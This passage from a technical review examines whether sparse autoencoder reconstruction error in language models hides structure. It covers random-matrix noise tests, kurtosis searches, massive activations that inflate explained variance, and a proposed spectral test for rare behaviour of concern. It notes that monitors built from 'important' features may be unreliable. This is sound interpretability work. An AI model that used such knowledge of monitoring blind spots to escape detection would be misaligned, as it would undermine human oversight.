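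FastICA, the most popular method, does worse. It repeatedly adjusts a direction to make the projected data less Gaussian, and Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) proved in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* that it needs about d⁴ samples to find a single hidden direction in their model. In their simulations with d² samples, its estimate overlapped with the hidden direction no more than a random guess would. Stochastic gradient descent on a smoothed objective needed only about d² samples, but the smoothing had to be tuned to the data.

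With d = 3,584, d² is about 13 million and d⁴ about 165 trillion. These are scaling laws with unknown constants, so neither number is an actual sample requirement. But Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens, which suggests that the better methods are feasible and that FastICA in its worst case is not. Strong structure can also greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Ricci and colleagues found that FastICA recovered a non-Gaussian direction from patches of natural images with only about d² samples.

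### A factor that is absent from the covariance

The rare feature above adds a little variance, so enough data would eventually reveal it to PCA. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, analyse a case where no amount of data would. In their spiked cumulant model, each data vector is

x = s u + S(t v + z)

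where u and v are two nearly perpendicular directions of length about 1, z is Gaussian noise, and s and t are random factors with mean zero. The matrix S shrinks the data along v just enough to bring the variance there back to 1. The factors depend on each other but are uncorrelated. In the main example, s is Gaussian with variance 1, and t is √2 when s is far from zero in either direction and −√2 when it is close. Knowing s determines t completely, yet their correlation is zero because positive and negative values of s cancel. The covariance matrix is therefore the identity plus a spike along u, and v doesn't appear in it.

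The researchers compared several methods when n is a fixed multiple of d. The autoencoders in the comparison have one hidden unit. They multiply x by a learned direction w, apply a fixed function to the result, and multiply w by the output to get the reconstruction. In the table, a method "recovers" the true direction if its estimate's overlap with that direction stays above chance as d grows, even if the estimate is far from perfect.

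| Method | Recovers u | Recovers v |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, or an autoencoder with a linear unit | Yes | No |
| Approximate message passing | Yes | Yes |
| Autoencoder with a ReLU, ELU, GELU, Swish or sigmoid unit | Yes | Yes |
| Autoencoder with a tanh unit | Yes | No |
| Autoencoder with a quadratic unit | No | No |

The researchers treat approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm that here uses the joint distribution of s and t, as a proxy for the best that efficient computation can do. It begins to recover both directions at the sample size where PCA begins to recover u, which is n = d in the example. The nonlinear autoencoders need somewhat more data.

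They need far fewer than d² samples because finding u helps them find v. Early in training, w picks up some overlap with u, which is easy to find from variance. The dependence between s and t then gives the training gradient a component along v, whose size is set by the average of s²t. If that average is zero and the average of s³t is not, tanh recovers v and ReLU fails. If s and t are independent, u no longer helps, and Conde Mendes and colleagues argue that message passing then fails when the number of samples is any fixed multiple of d. A rare behaviour that tends to accompany some conspicuous property of the text might therefore be much easier to find than its own variance suggests.

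The autoencoder that recovers both directions has the higher reconstruction loss. With one hidden unit, every reconstruction lies along w. The closest point to x on that line is its linear projection, so a nonlinear unit can at best match a linear one. The best linear projection is onto u, the direction of greatest variance. In the example, the variance is 2 along u, 1 along v and 1.5 along the direction halfway between them. Turning w from u to the halfway direction therefore raises the expected squared error of a linear autoencoder by 0.5, and replacing the linear unit with a nonlinear one cannot lower the error.

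The researchers tested whether the lower loss helped on a classification task in which the labels were the sign of the data along v. The linear autoencoder's direction performed at chance, while the directions from the nonlinear autoencoders that had recovered v did substantially better. ReLU had a higher test loss than ELU but classified better once there was enough data.

The paper proves its results on early training dynamics. Its results at finite n/d come from the replica method of statistical physics, which is not rigorous, but they agree closely with simulations in 2,000 dimensions. The model has one hidden unit and no sparsity penalty, so it is much simpler than an SAE with a million features. The results still show that reconstruction error, and hence the fraction of variance unexplained, can rank two representations in the wrong order.

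The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix also leave out the information in its eigenvectors. Chen and Li constructed random symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues follow exactly the law for pure noise but whose eigenvectors are distinguishable from those of noise. In one of their constructions, a single eigenvector is enough to distinguish the matrix from noise. These matrices are artificial and aren't covariance matrices, but the same limitation applies to dictionary error. A noise-like spectrum doesn't rule out eigenvectors that line up with particular neurons or with directions already in the dictionary.

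### Tests that use more than variance

*Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace* (Mao and Wein, 2021) gives an efficient alternative to climbing for rare features. The method computes a covariance matrix that weights each vector by its squared length minus the average squared length, then takes the leading eigenvector. Vectors from tokens on which the feature fires tend to be longer, so they get positive weights, while the contributions of ordinary tokens mostly cancel. The method needs one eigenvector calculation and no starting guess. If the feature has the same overall variance as the noise, it works when dp is well below √n and n is much larger than d.

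A rough calculation extends this to a feature of any length a in noise of variance 1. Under noise alone, the weights have a standard deviation of √(2d), and the weighted matrix behaves like a symmetric random matrix, for which the detection condition is about

pa⁴ > d√(2/n)

In the running example, the left side is 16 and the right side is about 10, so this fourth-moment method should detect a feature that ordinary PCA misses. However, it beats PCA only when a² exceeds √(2d), which means the feature must be longer than about 15 percent of a typical error vector. For a weaker feature, a tenth as long as a typical error vector and firing on one token in 100,000, it would need about 156 billion samples, while PCA would need 28 billion.

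If a feature is strong enough, a researcher can skip the matrix and sort tokens by error length, an option Mao and Wein also mention. In the example, the squared length of the noise averages 3,584 with a standard deviation of 85, and the feature adds about 400 when it fires. About a dozen of the 25 tokens on which the feature fires would have a squared error length above 3,984, along with perhaps one token on which it doesn't fire.

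Both methods depend on ordinary errors having almost constant length, which is true of ideal noise but not of real dictionary errors. For example, Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in the context are harder to reconstruct. Variation in length also creates excess kurtosis even when no feature is present. If the standard deviation of the noise variance across tokens is half its mean, the excess kurtosis is 0.75 in every direction. A kurtosis search on real errors therefore needs a null model with the same variation in length.

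A test for non-Gaussian structure also needs to account for the search over projections. In *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) study pure Gaussian data in which the number of samples is a fixed multiple of the dimension. Some projections of such data are noticeably non-Gaussian, and they determine exactly which shapes a large class of gradient-based algorithms can find. Only a shape outside that set suggests real structure. For smaller samples, Grozavescu and Girolami prove that when the number of samples n is even and the noise has at least n − 1 dimensions, some direction containing no signal has a sample excess kurtosis of exactly −2, the value for a fair coin flip.

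Testing on fresh data exposes these false discoveries, because kurtosis that arose by chance disappears in a second sample. But as Grozavescu and Girolami point out, the search still has not found the right direction. Searching fewer dimensions does help. In their experiments, increasing the number of searched dimensions from 2 to 32 raised the required signal gain by a factor of roughly 2.5. For dictionary error, a researcher might search only the directions that one later component of the model takes its input from, but this would miss anything outside them.

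### Comparing a dictionary on real and Gaussian data

Another approach is to train the same kind of dictionary on real vectors and on Gaussian ones. Gaussian data have no sparse features, so a wider dictionary helps only because one of its directions is more likely to lie near a given data vector by chance. In 768 dimensions, the best of 16,384 random directions captures about 2.5 percent of a noise vector's squared length, and the best of 64 times as many captures about 3.6 percent. A dictionary that improves much faster than this with width must be using structure in its data.

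In 2024, Gao and colleagues ran an early version of this control on Gaussian noise, with 32 active features per token. The width exponent was −0.04 for the noise and about −0.26 for GPT-2 small, which is good evidence that the GPT-2 activations, taken as a whole, are not Gaussian noise. Gao and colleagues used the result to explain the bend in their scaling curves, but they called this explanation a hypothesis and wrote that they did not fully understand the constant term.

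The control does not establish that the dictionary error is noise, because it involved training on whole activations and not on the error. A closer control would compare a dictionary trained on the error with one trained on Gaussian vectors that have the same covariance. Any difference in how well the two learn would then have to come from something other than covariance. This would still test the error as a whole, and a comparison of average losses would probably miss the rare feature in the running example, because learning that feature perfectly would reduce the mean squared error by at most 0.04 out of 3,584, or about 0.001%.

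Fourth moments also miss some structure. Mao and Wein note that a feature that is zero on two thirds of tokens, and +1 or −1 equally often on the rest, has exactly the kurtosis of a Gaussian. Higher moments would reveal this feature. But a dense signal could have a Gaussian distribution, with the same variance as noise in every direction, and the model could still compute with it. No test of the error's distribution alone could distinguish such a signal from noise, however large the sample. Detecting it requires comparing the error with something else, such as the original activation, the text or the model's later computation.

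## Observation: spectra measured in real models

In the middle layers of ten language models, a single direction accounts for between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance of the activations. Real spectra are therefore very different from the spectrum of isotropic noise. Most published work on them concerns whole activations rather than SAE reconstruction error. They still matter for the error because a very uneven spectrum can make an SAE look far more accurate than it is, and some researchers have treated every departure from the noise spectrum as meaningful structure.

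### Comparisons with the Marchenko–Pastur law

Ettori uses the law to shrink networks one layer at a time, with a method called RMT-KD. The method collects activations on a small calibration set, estimates the noise variance σ² and the upper edge λ₊, and keeps only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed that edge. It then fine-tunes the smaller network to match the previous version's outputs. On three two-way text classification tasks, RMT-KD removed 81 percent of the parameters of BERT-base, an older Google language model, and average accuracy rose by 1.8 percent.

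Ettori describes the outlier directions as task-relevant and, in the full thesis, calls their eigenvalues carriers of "causal information". The compression results are weak evidence for this, because fine-tuning lets the smaller network relearn what the projection removed and a two-way classification needs little information. A better control would keep the same number of directions but choose them differently, then fine-tune identically. In the summary, Ettori instead compares the results with those of other distillation methods, such as DistilBERT, which removed 43 percent of the parameters.

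The noise edge in RMT-KD is also adjustable. Ettori sets σ² from a quantile of the observed eigenvalues and finds that quantiles around the median give the best trade-off between model size and accuracy. Choosing the quantile this way is sensible for setting a compression level, but it doesn't measure where the noise ends.

In *EigenTrack*, Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025) apply the Marchenko–Pastur law to hallucination, meaning fluent but false output. As a model writes, they join the activations from several layers, stack the vectors for the most recent tokens into a matrix, and compute its spectrum. They summarise each spectrum in 22 numbers, including the largest eigenvalues and the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law, and train a small recurrent network to classify the sequence. They hypothesise that activations lose structure and drift towards noise when a model hallucinates.

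The detector works fairly well. With the best type of recurrent network, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.94 across seven models. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random hallucinated example above a random factual one. On LLaMa 7B it scored 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the closest competitor that Ettori lists.

A good score doesn't validate the noise model, because a trained classifier can use the distance from any fixed curve as long as that distance differs between the two classes. The detector may also be responding to a mismatch between question and passage rather than to noise. In the factual examples, the model answered a question that belonged to the passage it was given, while in the hallucinated examples it answered an unrelated question.

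The argument for the noise model is weak. Ettori and colleagues argue that LayerNorm, a rescaling step inside each transformer block, leaves activations centred and weakly correlated. But LayerNorm subtracts the mean over the coordinates of one token's vector, while the law requires each coordinate to have zero mean over many tokens. The LLaMa, Qwen and Mistral models use a variant, RMSNorm, that doesn't subtract a mean.

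The windows are also very short. With 30 tokens and 4,096 dimensions from a single layer, c is about 137. Independent isotropic noise would produce 30 nonzero eigenvalues, all within about 18 percent of their average, and a spike would need nearly 12 times the noise variance to cross the detection threshold. Consecutive tokens share a topic and a style, so their spectra should depart from this baseline whether or not the model is hallucinating. The measured spectra also only partly fit the hypothesis. Hallucinated text had a more even spread of eigenvalues, as predicted, but its leading eigenvalues were larger, when the hypothesis predicts smaller ones.

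### One direction with most of the variance

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the most extreme outlier in these spectra. They collected five million activations from the middle layer of each of ten models, ranging from GPT-2 and the small Pythia models to Llama-3.1-70B, and trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features per token on these activations.

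The dominant direction comes from massive activations, which are huge values in a few coordinates on a few tokens. Early layers produce these values, which turn the tokens into "attention sinks" that attract attention from later tokens largely regardless of content. In GPT-2, the effect comes almost entirely from the first token of each text. Leaving that token out lowers the direction's share of the variance from 97 to 4 percent, and the drop in Llama-3.1-8B is similar. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share falls only from 99.9 to 99.7 percent, so dropping first tokens does not remove the effect in every model.

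This direction can hide most of the reconstruction error. Let v₁ be the first principal component, w₁ its share of the total variance, and split the dictionary error into a part along v₁ and a part perpendicular to it. The squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of e. The variance along v₁ is w₁ times the total and the variance outside it is (1 − w₁) times the total, so

FVU = w₁ × FVU(along v₁) + (1 − w₁) × FVU(outside v₁)

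SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, because errors there are so costly. The first term is then negligible, which leaves

FVU(outside v₁) / FVU ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.99888 and the factor is about 890. The SAEs explain 99.96 percent of the variance, which sounds nearly perfect, but they leave 33 percent of the variance outside v₁ unexplained. Across the nine models that Delisle and Tan checked, the approximation was accurate to within 0.2 percent. Six of them show how much the factor varies:

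| Model | Variance along v₁ | FVU | FVU outside v₁ | Ratio | FVU outside v₁ when the SAE trains without v₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 | 13.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 22 | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 | 24.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 892 | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 4.5 | 20.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 | 21.5% |

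Qwen's dictionary has by far the best FVU in the table but the worst reconstruction error outside one direction.

This affects some published dictionaries more than others. The median ratio is between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, partly because their makers exclude special tokens or rescale each activation. It is about 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. Gemma Scope has exceptions, such as a dictionary of about 128,000 features at layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, which leaves 17.5 percent of the total variance unexplained but 27.2 percent of the variance outside v₁. At the neighbouring layer 20, the scaling curve of Engels and colleagues gives 25 percent for a dictionary of that size, which is closer to the higher figure.

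Results from Qwen Scope, a set of dictionaries for Qwen3 models, show that a small fraction of tokens can cause both a dominant direction and a high FVU. Qwen Scope's developers removed activations with extreme norms before training. When Delisle and Tan included those activations in their evaluation at layer 7, the dominant direction accounted for 99.7 percent of the variance and the FVU exceeded 100 percent, which is worse than always predicting the mean. Without the extreme 0.8 percent of tokens, the direction's share fell to 2.9 percent and the FVU to 24 percent.

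### Training without the dominant direction

To correct the problem, Delisle and Tan subtract the component along v₁ from each activation and train the SAE on the rest. They then add the component back to the reconstruction, so the language model still receives the values its attention sinks depend on.

In Qwen-2.5-7B this lowered the error outside v₁ by 34 percent. It also lowered the increase in prediction loss caused by running the model on reconstructed activations by 44 percent. An SAE with 63 active features plus the extra number that carries the v₁ component kept 99 percent of the improvement, so the gain isn't simply due to that extra number. In the other models the error outside v₁ fell by only 1 to 5 percent, which means that in most of these models massive activations hide a large error but cause little of it.

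The large gain in Qwen comes from the way an SAE represents the dominant direction. To reproduce an activation a·v₁, an SAE can use one feature along v₁ with strength a. It can also use two features,

d₊ = cos θ · v₁ + sin θ · u and d₋ = cos θ · v₁ − sin θ · u

each with strength a/(2 cos θ), because the two u components cancel. The direction u can be anything perpendicular to v₁, so there are infinitely many exact solutions, and TopK has no preference among those that stay within its limit on active features. On tokens with massive activations, the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen spent about 63 of their 64 active features on ones partly aligned with v₁. In Qwen they spent 27 of 64 on ordinary tokens too, which left far fewer for everything else.

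These overlapping features also distort measures of importance. Removing one of them leaves the u component of its partner uncancelled, which damages the model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. A team that built a monitor from the "most important" features would mostly be using features specific to one training run. A small penalty on feature strength, which favours the single aligned feature, raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 6 to 95 percent and changed the reconstruction error by less than 1 percent.

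The same mechanism can add structure to the dictionary error that is absent from the model. In Qwen, the squared error outside v₁ was 18 times as large on tokens with massive activations as on ordinary ones. Based on the published averages, those tokens make up 1.9 percent of the text but account for about a quarter of the error outside v₁. Training without v₁ cuts their share of that error to about 5 percent. A spectral test on the original SAE's error could easily detect a pattern caused by imperfect cancellation between features rather than by concepts the SAE failed to learn.

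### Does an outlier carry task-relevant information?

The dominant direction, v₁, is a very clear outlier, so it is a good test of Ettori's inference that outlier directions are task-relevant. Delisle and Tan trained linear probes on four text classification tasks covering sentiment, news topics and emotions. Average accuracy in Qwen-2.5-7B was 86.2 percent with the full activation and 86.3 percent without v₁, so the remaining 0.1 percent of the variance contained everything the probes needed. With v₁ alone, accuracy was 38.7 percent, barely above the roughly 35 percent expected from guessing.

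The model itself depends heavily on the direction, though. Delisle and Tan edited activations while the model was running and measured its prediction loss, where lower is better:

| Model | No edit | Fix v₁ component at its mean | Fix it at its mean for each token position | Remove second component | Remove a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 4.22 | 3.94 |
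| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.75 | 2.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.58 | 2.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.67 | 2.76 |

In Llama, fixing the component at its overall mean severely damages the model, but replacing it with the average for that token position does no measurable harm. The model therefore depends on the value being present, even though the value carries almost no information about the text beyond the token's position. The second principal component is very probably an outlier too. Removing it makes no difference in Qwen and slightly improves Gemma-2-9B's predictions.

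So one outlier can be essential to the computation without carrying content while another is dispensable, and the size of their eigenvalues doesn't distinguish them. The probe results are also evidence against the assumption that low-variance directions are noise, the assumption that matters most for dictionary error.

### Unequal variance without training

Even an untrained network can have a spectrum that differs from isotropic noise. Delisle and Tan ran the same text through Pythia-160M and three randomly initialised copies of it. In the trained model, the first principal component accounted for about 5 percent of the variance at the input and more than 92 percent by layer 3. In the untrained copies, its share stayed between 3.7 and 5.0 percent at every layer, so training creates this massive direction.

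But even 3.7 percent of the variance is far too much for the top eigenvalue of isotropic activations. The average across the 768 dimensions is 0.13 percent, so the top eigenvalue in the untrained copies is roughly 29 to 39 times the average. With 65,705 activations, the Marchenko–Pastur edge is only 1.23 times the average, so even an untrained network fails the isotropy test. This is probably because text repeats words. Every occurrence of "the" enters the network as the same random vector, and "the" makes up around a twentieth of English text.

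Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, prove a more general result. Suppose the data are Gaussian and the j-th eigenvalue of their covariance falls as j^(−α), with α above 1. Pass them through one layer with random Gaussian weights and a polynomial activation function of degree p. Given enough input dimensions, the j-th eigenvalue of the output is then, up to constant factors,

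(log^(p−1)(j + 1) / j)^α

for nearly all j. The layer inherits the exponent α from the data, with only a logarithmic correction.

Their experiments suggest that this extends beyond the theorem. They measured the spectrum of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, in three kinds of network, and it was close to a power law in every layer both before and after training. Training changed the exponent somewhat. It was −1.35 for the images themselves, between −1.13 and −1.34 in the layers of an untrained ResNet-20, and between −1.40 and −1.53 in the last layers of the three trained networks. These are image networks, so the exact exponents may not carry over to language models.

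Applying a noise edge to such a spectrum gives almost arbitrary results. Suppose there are 3,584 dimensions, the 247,000 samples of the earlier example, and eigenvalues proportional to j^(−1.31), the exponent that Paquette and colleagues use in their simulations. About 160 directions lie above the noise edge if σ² is the average eigenvalue, but about 1,500 do if σ² is the median, which is close to the setting that worked best for compression. Neither number is a count of learned features, because an untrained layer can produce the same spectrum.

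The power law reflects the structure of the input. Dictionary error comes from the same activations, so its variance could be uneven for the same reason, and a useful null has to allow for that unevenness.

### The spectrum of what a linear model leaves over

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) also studied what a sum of directions does not capture in image embeddings, the vectors an image model produces. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, they describe each image by a few labelled concepts, such as shape, colour and position. For each value of a concept, they average the embeddings of all images with that value. They then approximate each image's embedding as the sum of the averages for its concept values.

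The fit was scored after keeping only the directions that linear probes for the concepts use and whitening the result (rescaling it to equal variance in every direction). The sum explained 40 to 60 percent of the variance in the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families of image models, compared with 12 to 42 percent for a random baseline. Models with a better fit also did better on combinations of concepts that the probes had not seen in training.

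About half of the whitened variance is therefore left over. Whitening nearly guarantees that no singular value of this remainder dominates, so the lack of a dominant one doesn't show that the remainder is unstructured. If every combination of concepts appears equally often, the fitted part and the remainder are uncorrelated, so their covariance matrices add up to the whitened total, which is the identity. No eigenvalue of the remainder's covariance can then exceed 1. If the fit explains 60 percent of the variance, the average eigenvalue is 0.4 and the largest is at most 2.5 times that. The singular values are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues, so the largest is at most about 1.6 times the typical one, whatever the remainder contains.

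Even without whitening, a flat spectrum would be weak evidence that the error lacks structure. Suppose two concepts a and b each take the values +1 and −1, and the embedding is a·u + b·v + ab·w. Averaging recovers a·u and b·v but leaves ab·w, which depends entirely on the two concepts. Six such concepts form 15 pairs. If each pair had its own perpendicular direction of equal strength, the remainder would have 15 equal eigenvalues, even though it could be predicted exactly from the concept labels. Many unlearned sparse features can also produce a flat spectrum in a language model's dictionary error.

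### The missing measurement

The main gap in the evidence is that none of these studies compares the dictionary error of a language model with a calibrated random-matrix null. Ettori's work compares whole activations with the Marchenko–Pastur law, Paquette and colleagues study layer outputs, and Uselis and colleagues study image embeddings. Comparing the covariance of the error e with what a realistic noise model predicts would address the question most directly.

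The closest published figure comes from Delisle and Tan, who found that error along v₁ makes up less than 0.3 percent of the total dictionary error. If the error were spread equally over the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen-2.5-7B, each would hold 0.028 percent, so the error along v₁ could have up to about 11 times the average variance. The noise edge in the running example is only 1.26 times the average, so the bound doesn't settle whether v₁ is an outlier in the error. The FVU outside v₁ gives only a total for all the other directions.

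## How to build a valid spectral test of dictionary error

A researcher could use existing SAEs to make the missing comparison between dictionary error and a realistic noise model. The procedure below is a proposal, but statisticians have tried most of its parts on other data. The hardest part is choosing the null model, which specifies what the error would look like without the structure in question.

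### Why isotropic noise is the wrong comparison

The Marchenko–Pastur bulk, which Ettori calls a calibrated reference for noise-like activations, is a poor reference for dictionary error. The error probably inherits some of the uneven variance found even in untrained networks, so its spectrum could depart from the bulk even if the dictionary missed no features.

Correlation between neighbouring tokens also reduces the effective sample size. Engels and colleagues took 300 texts of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which left the 247,000 activations of the running example. *Cleaning large-dimensional covariance matrices for correlated samples* (2021) gives the effective number as n(1 − e^(−1/τ)), or roughly n/τ, if the correlation decays exponentially over τ tokens. With τ = 10, the 247,000 tokens are equivalent to about 23,500 independent ones, and the noise range widens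 from 0.77–1.26 to roughly 0.37–1.93.

Replacing n with a smaller number is only a rough correction. *Eigenvalue density of empirical covariance matrix for correlated samples* (Burda, Jurkiewicz and Wacław) derives the whole spectrum for correlated samples, but the researcher has to supply the correlations. A model in which correlations decay exponentially also leaves out anything that lasts for a whole text, such as the writer's style, which *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes is nearly constant within a sequence.

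Suppose the error is isotropic noise, but 5 percent of its variance comes from a vector that is constant within each text and random between texts. The true covariance is still isotropic, but a sample of 300 texts contains only 300 such vectors, so their variance is concentrated in about 300 of the 3,584 dimensions. Each of these directions gains between 0.3 and 1.0 in variance, well above the detection threshold of 0.12. The spectrum would have about 300 outliers, the largest around twice the average, all due to which texts the researcher happened to choose.

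There is some evidence that real errors depend on earlier tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the signal along a feature's direction outlasts the tokens that activate the feature, and that earlier features help reconstruct later activations. The benefit disappeared in a control with shuffled activations.

Economists see the same problem in time series. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) simulated unrelated series, half of which changed very slowly. With 1,000 time points, the first principal component appeared to explain a third of the data. Predicting each series from its own past and analysing only the prediction errors removed this false component every time, even with 100 time points.

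The SAE also introduces structure into its own error. Suppose the activations are Gaussian with variance 1 along some feature's direction, and the SAE reconstructs that component perfectly when it exceeds 2 and sets it to zero otherwise. The feature fires on only 2.3 percent of tokens, but the error along its direction has 13 percent less variance than the activations and a skewness of −0.23. The SAE's threshold causes both differences, since the Gaussian activations contain no structure that the SAE could have missed.

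### A noise level that absorbs the structure

To use the Marchenko–Pastur law, a researcher has to choose σ². The obvious way is to estimate it from the error itself, but this can count missing structure as noise. *When Noise Estimation Hides Basis Misspecification in Repeated Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Grozavescu and Girolami, 2026) shows how this happens when reconstructing an unseen field, such as terrain, from indirect and noisy measurements. The reconstruction uses a fixed set of patterns, and anything they can't express ends up in the mismatch with the measurements. The noise level is the only parameter left to explain that mismatch, so its maximum-likelihood estimate is close to the average squared mismatch, which includes the missing structure.

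In the simulations, as more of the field fell outside the allowed patterns, the share of it within the model's stated uncertainty dropped from 85 to 33 percent. The same share for the measurements changed by only 2 percentage points, so a researcher checking only the measurements would not have noticed the drop.

An SAE's dictionary only loosely resembles the set of patterns, because an SAE is nonlinear. Suppose half the variance of e is noise and the rest comes from a dense Gaussian signal spread evenly over all directions. The average variance of e is then twice the noise level, and a Marchenko–Pastur curve with σ² set to that average fits perfectly. An independent measurement of the noise would reveal the signal, but there is no obvious way to get one from a language model, because running the same text through it twice gives the same activations, apart from rounding.

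What remains is the shape of the spectrum. S. John's sphericity statistic, from 1971, measures shape without needing σ²:

U = (1/d) × [(λ₁/λ̄ − 1)² + … + (λ_d/λ̄ − 1)²]

Here λ̄ is the mean of the sample eigenvalues. U is zero if they are all equal, and multiplying every error by the same number leaves it unchanged. For n independent samples of isotropic Gaussian noise, Grozavescu and Girolami give its exact mean as

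(d − 1)(d + 2) / ((n − 1)d + 2)

This is 0.0145 in the running example, with a standard deviation of about 2/n, or 0.000008. A single spike of θ = 0.2 raises U by only 0.000011, although the largest-eigenvalue test detects it almost every time. But 300 spikes of θ = 0.1, each below the detection threshold, raise U by about 0.00075, more than 90 standard deviations. Both tests are therefore worth running.

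U cannot detect an evenly spread Gaussian signal either, and it is very sensitive to violated assumptions. Its mean under pure noise is 0.15 with 23,500 effective samples, ten times its mean with 247,000.

Uneven error lengths can also cause false rejections. Using real terrain data, Grozavescu and Girolami gave each residual vector a random direction but kept its length, which makes the true covariance isotropic. With 100 samples, the test still rejected at least 95 percent of the time in 35 of 36 settings. *The Spurious Factor Dilemma* (2025) shows a similar effect on individual eigenvalues. In heavy-tailed data with one real factor, a second eigenvalue that matched no factor was well above the bulk, at 5.5 compared with about 7 for the real one.

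### Better nulls and what rejecting them would show

**Shuffled or sign-flipped coordinates.** Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, builds the null distribution from the data. In *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017), the researcher puts the errors in a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate, then shuffles each column separately. This preserves each coordinate's variance but destroys the correlations between coordinates. After 19 shuffles, the researcher keeps the largest eigenvalue from the unshuffled table if it exceeds the largest from every shuffled table, moves on to the second largest, and stops at the first failure.

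Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proved that this method finds the components that rise clearly above the noise when the noise is independent across coordinates and each component involves many coordinates. The proof doesn't cover data with many samples per dimension, such as the running example, which has 69.

Another weakness of shuffling is that it mixes long errors with short ones. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (Hong, Sheng and Dobriban, 2020) gives an example with one real component in noise of uneven variance, where shuffling found eleven. Its method instead flips the sign of each entry at random, which preserves the entry's size and position. With 19 flipped tables, the false-positive rate is at most 5 percent at any sample size, provided the noise entries are independent and symmetric around zero. If the noise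 is correlated within blocks, the method flips all the signs in a block together. In the paper's simulations, block flipping was the only method that stayed accurate as the correlation grew.

For dictionary error, a sensible block to sign-flip is one coordinate across one whole text. Flipping a token's entire vector would leave the spectrum unchanged, because (−e)(−e)ᵀ = eeᵀ. Flipping each block independently preserves the correlation between neighbouring tokens, while correlations between coordinates tend to cancel across texts. Rejecting this null would show that coordinates of the error vary together consistently from text to text. This is a fairly weak result, because the covariance of the activations could produce the same pattern.

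**Gaussian data through the same SAE.** A more demanding null is the SAE's reconstruction error on Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and ideally the same correlation between neighbouring tokens. Rejecting this null would show that the activations' covariance and the SAE's thresholds do not fully explain the error's spectrum.

However, an SAE may reconstruct Gaussian input poorly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a control that fed the model fresh Gaussian noise in place of every token. SAEs trained on the resulting activations often explained far less variance than the other SAEs in the study. A difference in total error would therefore mean little, so the test should compare the shapes of the spectra and report L0 for both kinds of input.

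A null with the same covariance as the reconstruction error e would be useless for a spectral test, because the two spectra would agree by construction. It is still a reasonable null for testing higher moments.

**An untrained network.** *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating the whole analysis on a network with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard methods found apparent responses to human emotion in a dead fish. Heap and colleagues compared SAEs on trained and randomised Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and in many settings the reconstruction and automatic interpretability scores were similar. One difference was that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the randomised models still responded to only one or a few.

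To apply this null, the researcher trains an SAE of the same width and L0 on the randomised network and compares the two error spectra. Rejecting the null would show that training the language model contributed to the structure. Failing to reject it would not show that the error is noise, because a random network still passes on the structure of the text. One narrower variant keeps the trained embeddings and randomises everything else, which shows how much of the structure the embeddings supply.

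**Other training seeds.** SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights learn different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30 percent of the 131,000 features in a dictionary for Llama 3 8B were shared across seeds. A direction that appears in the error of one SAE but not in the error of SAEs trained with other seeds is probably an accident of training.

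The comparison should use subspaces as well as single directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that the features which failed to recur still occupied much the same region of activation space in each SAE. Any overlap should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. With two random 50-dimensional subspaces of a 3,584-dimensional space, a vector in one has on average about 1.4 percent of its squared length in the other. Recurrence across seeds would show that the structure doesn't depend on one training run, but the structure could still come from a bias that all SAEs of that design share.

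### The procedure

1. Choose texts in which the behaviour of concern occurs, because its direction may otherwise be too rare to detect, and add texts without it that match in topic, format and length. Many short extracts are better than a few long ones. Fifty tokens from each of 5,000 documents give about as many tokens as Engels and colleagues used, from 17 times as many texts. Leave out texts from the SAE's training data, since the SAE has already adapted to them.

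2. Split the sample in half by text, keeping texts from the same source or template together. A random split by token would put every text in both halves, and the 300 spurious directions in the earlier example would recur almost perfectly.

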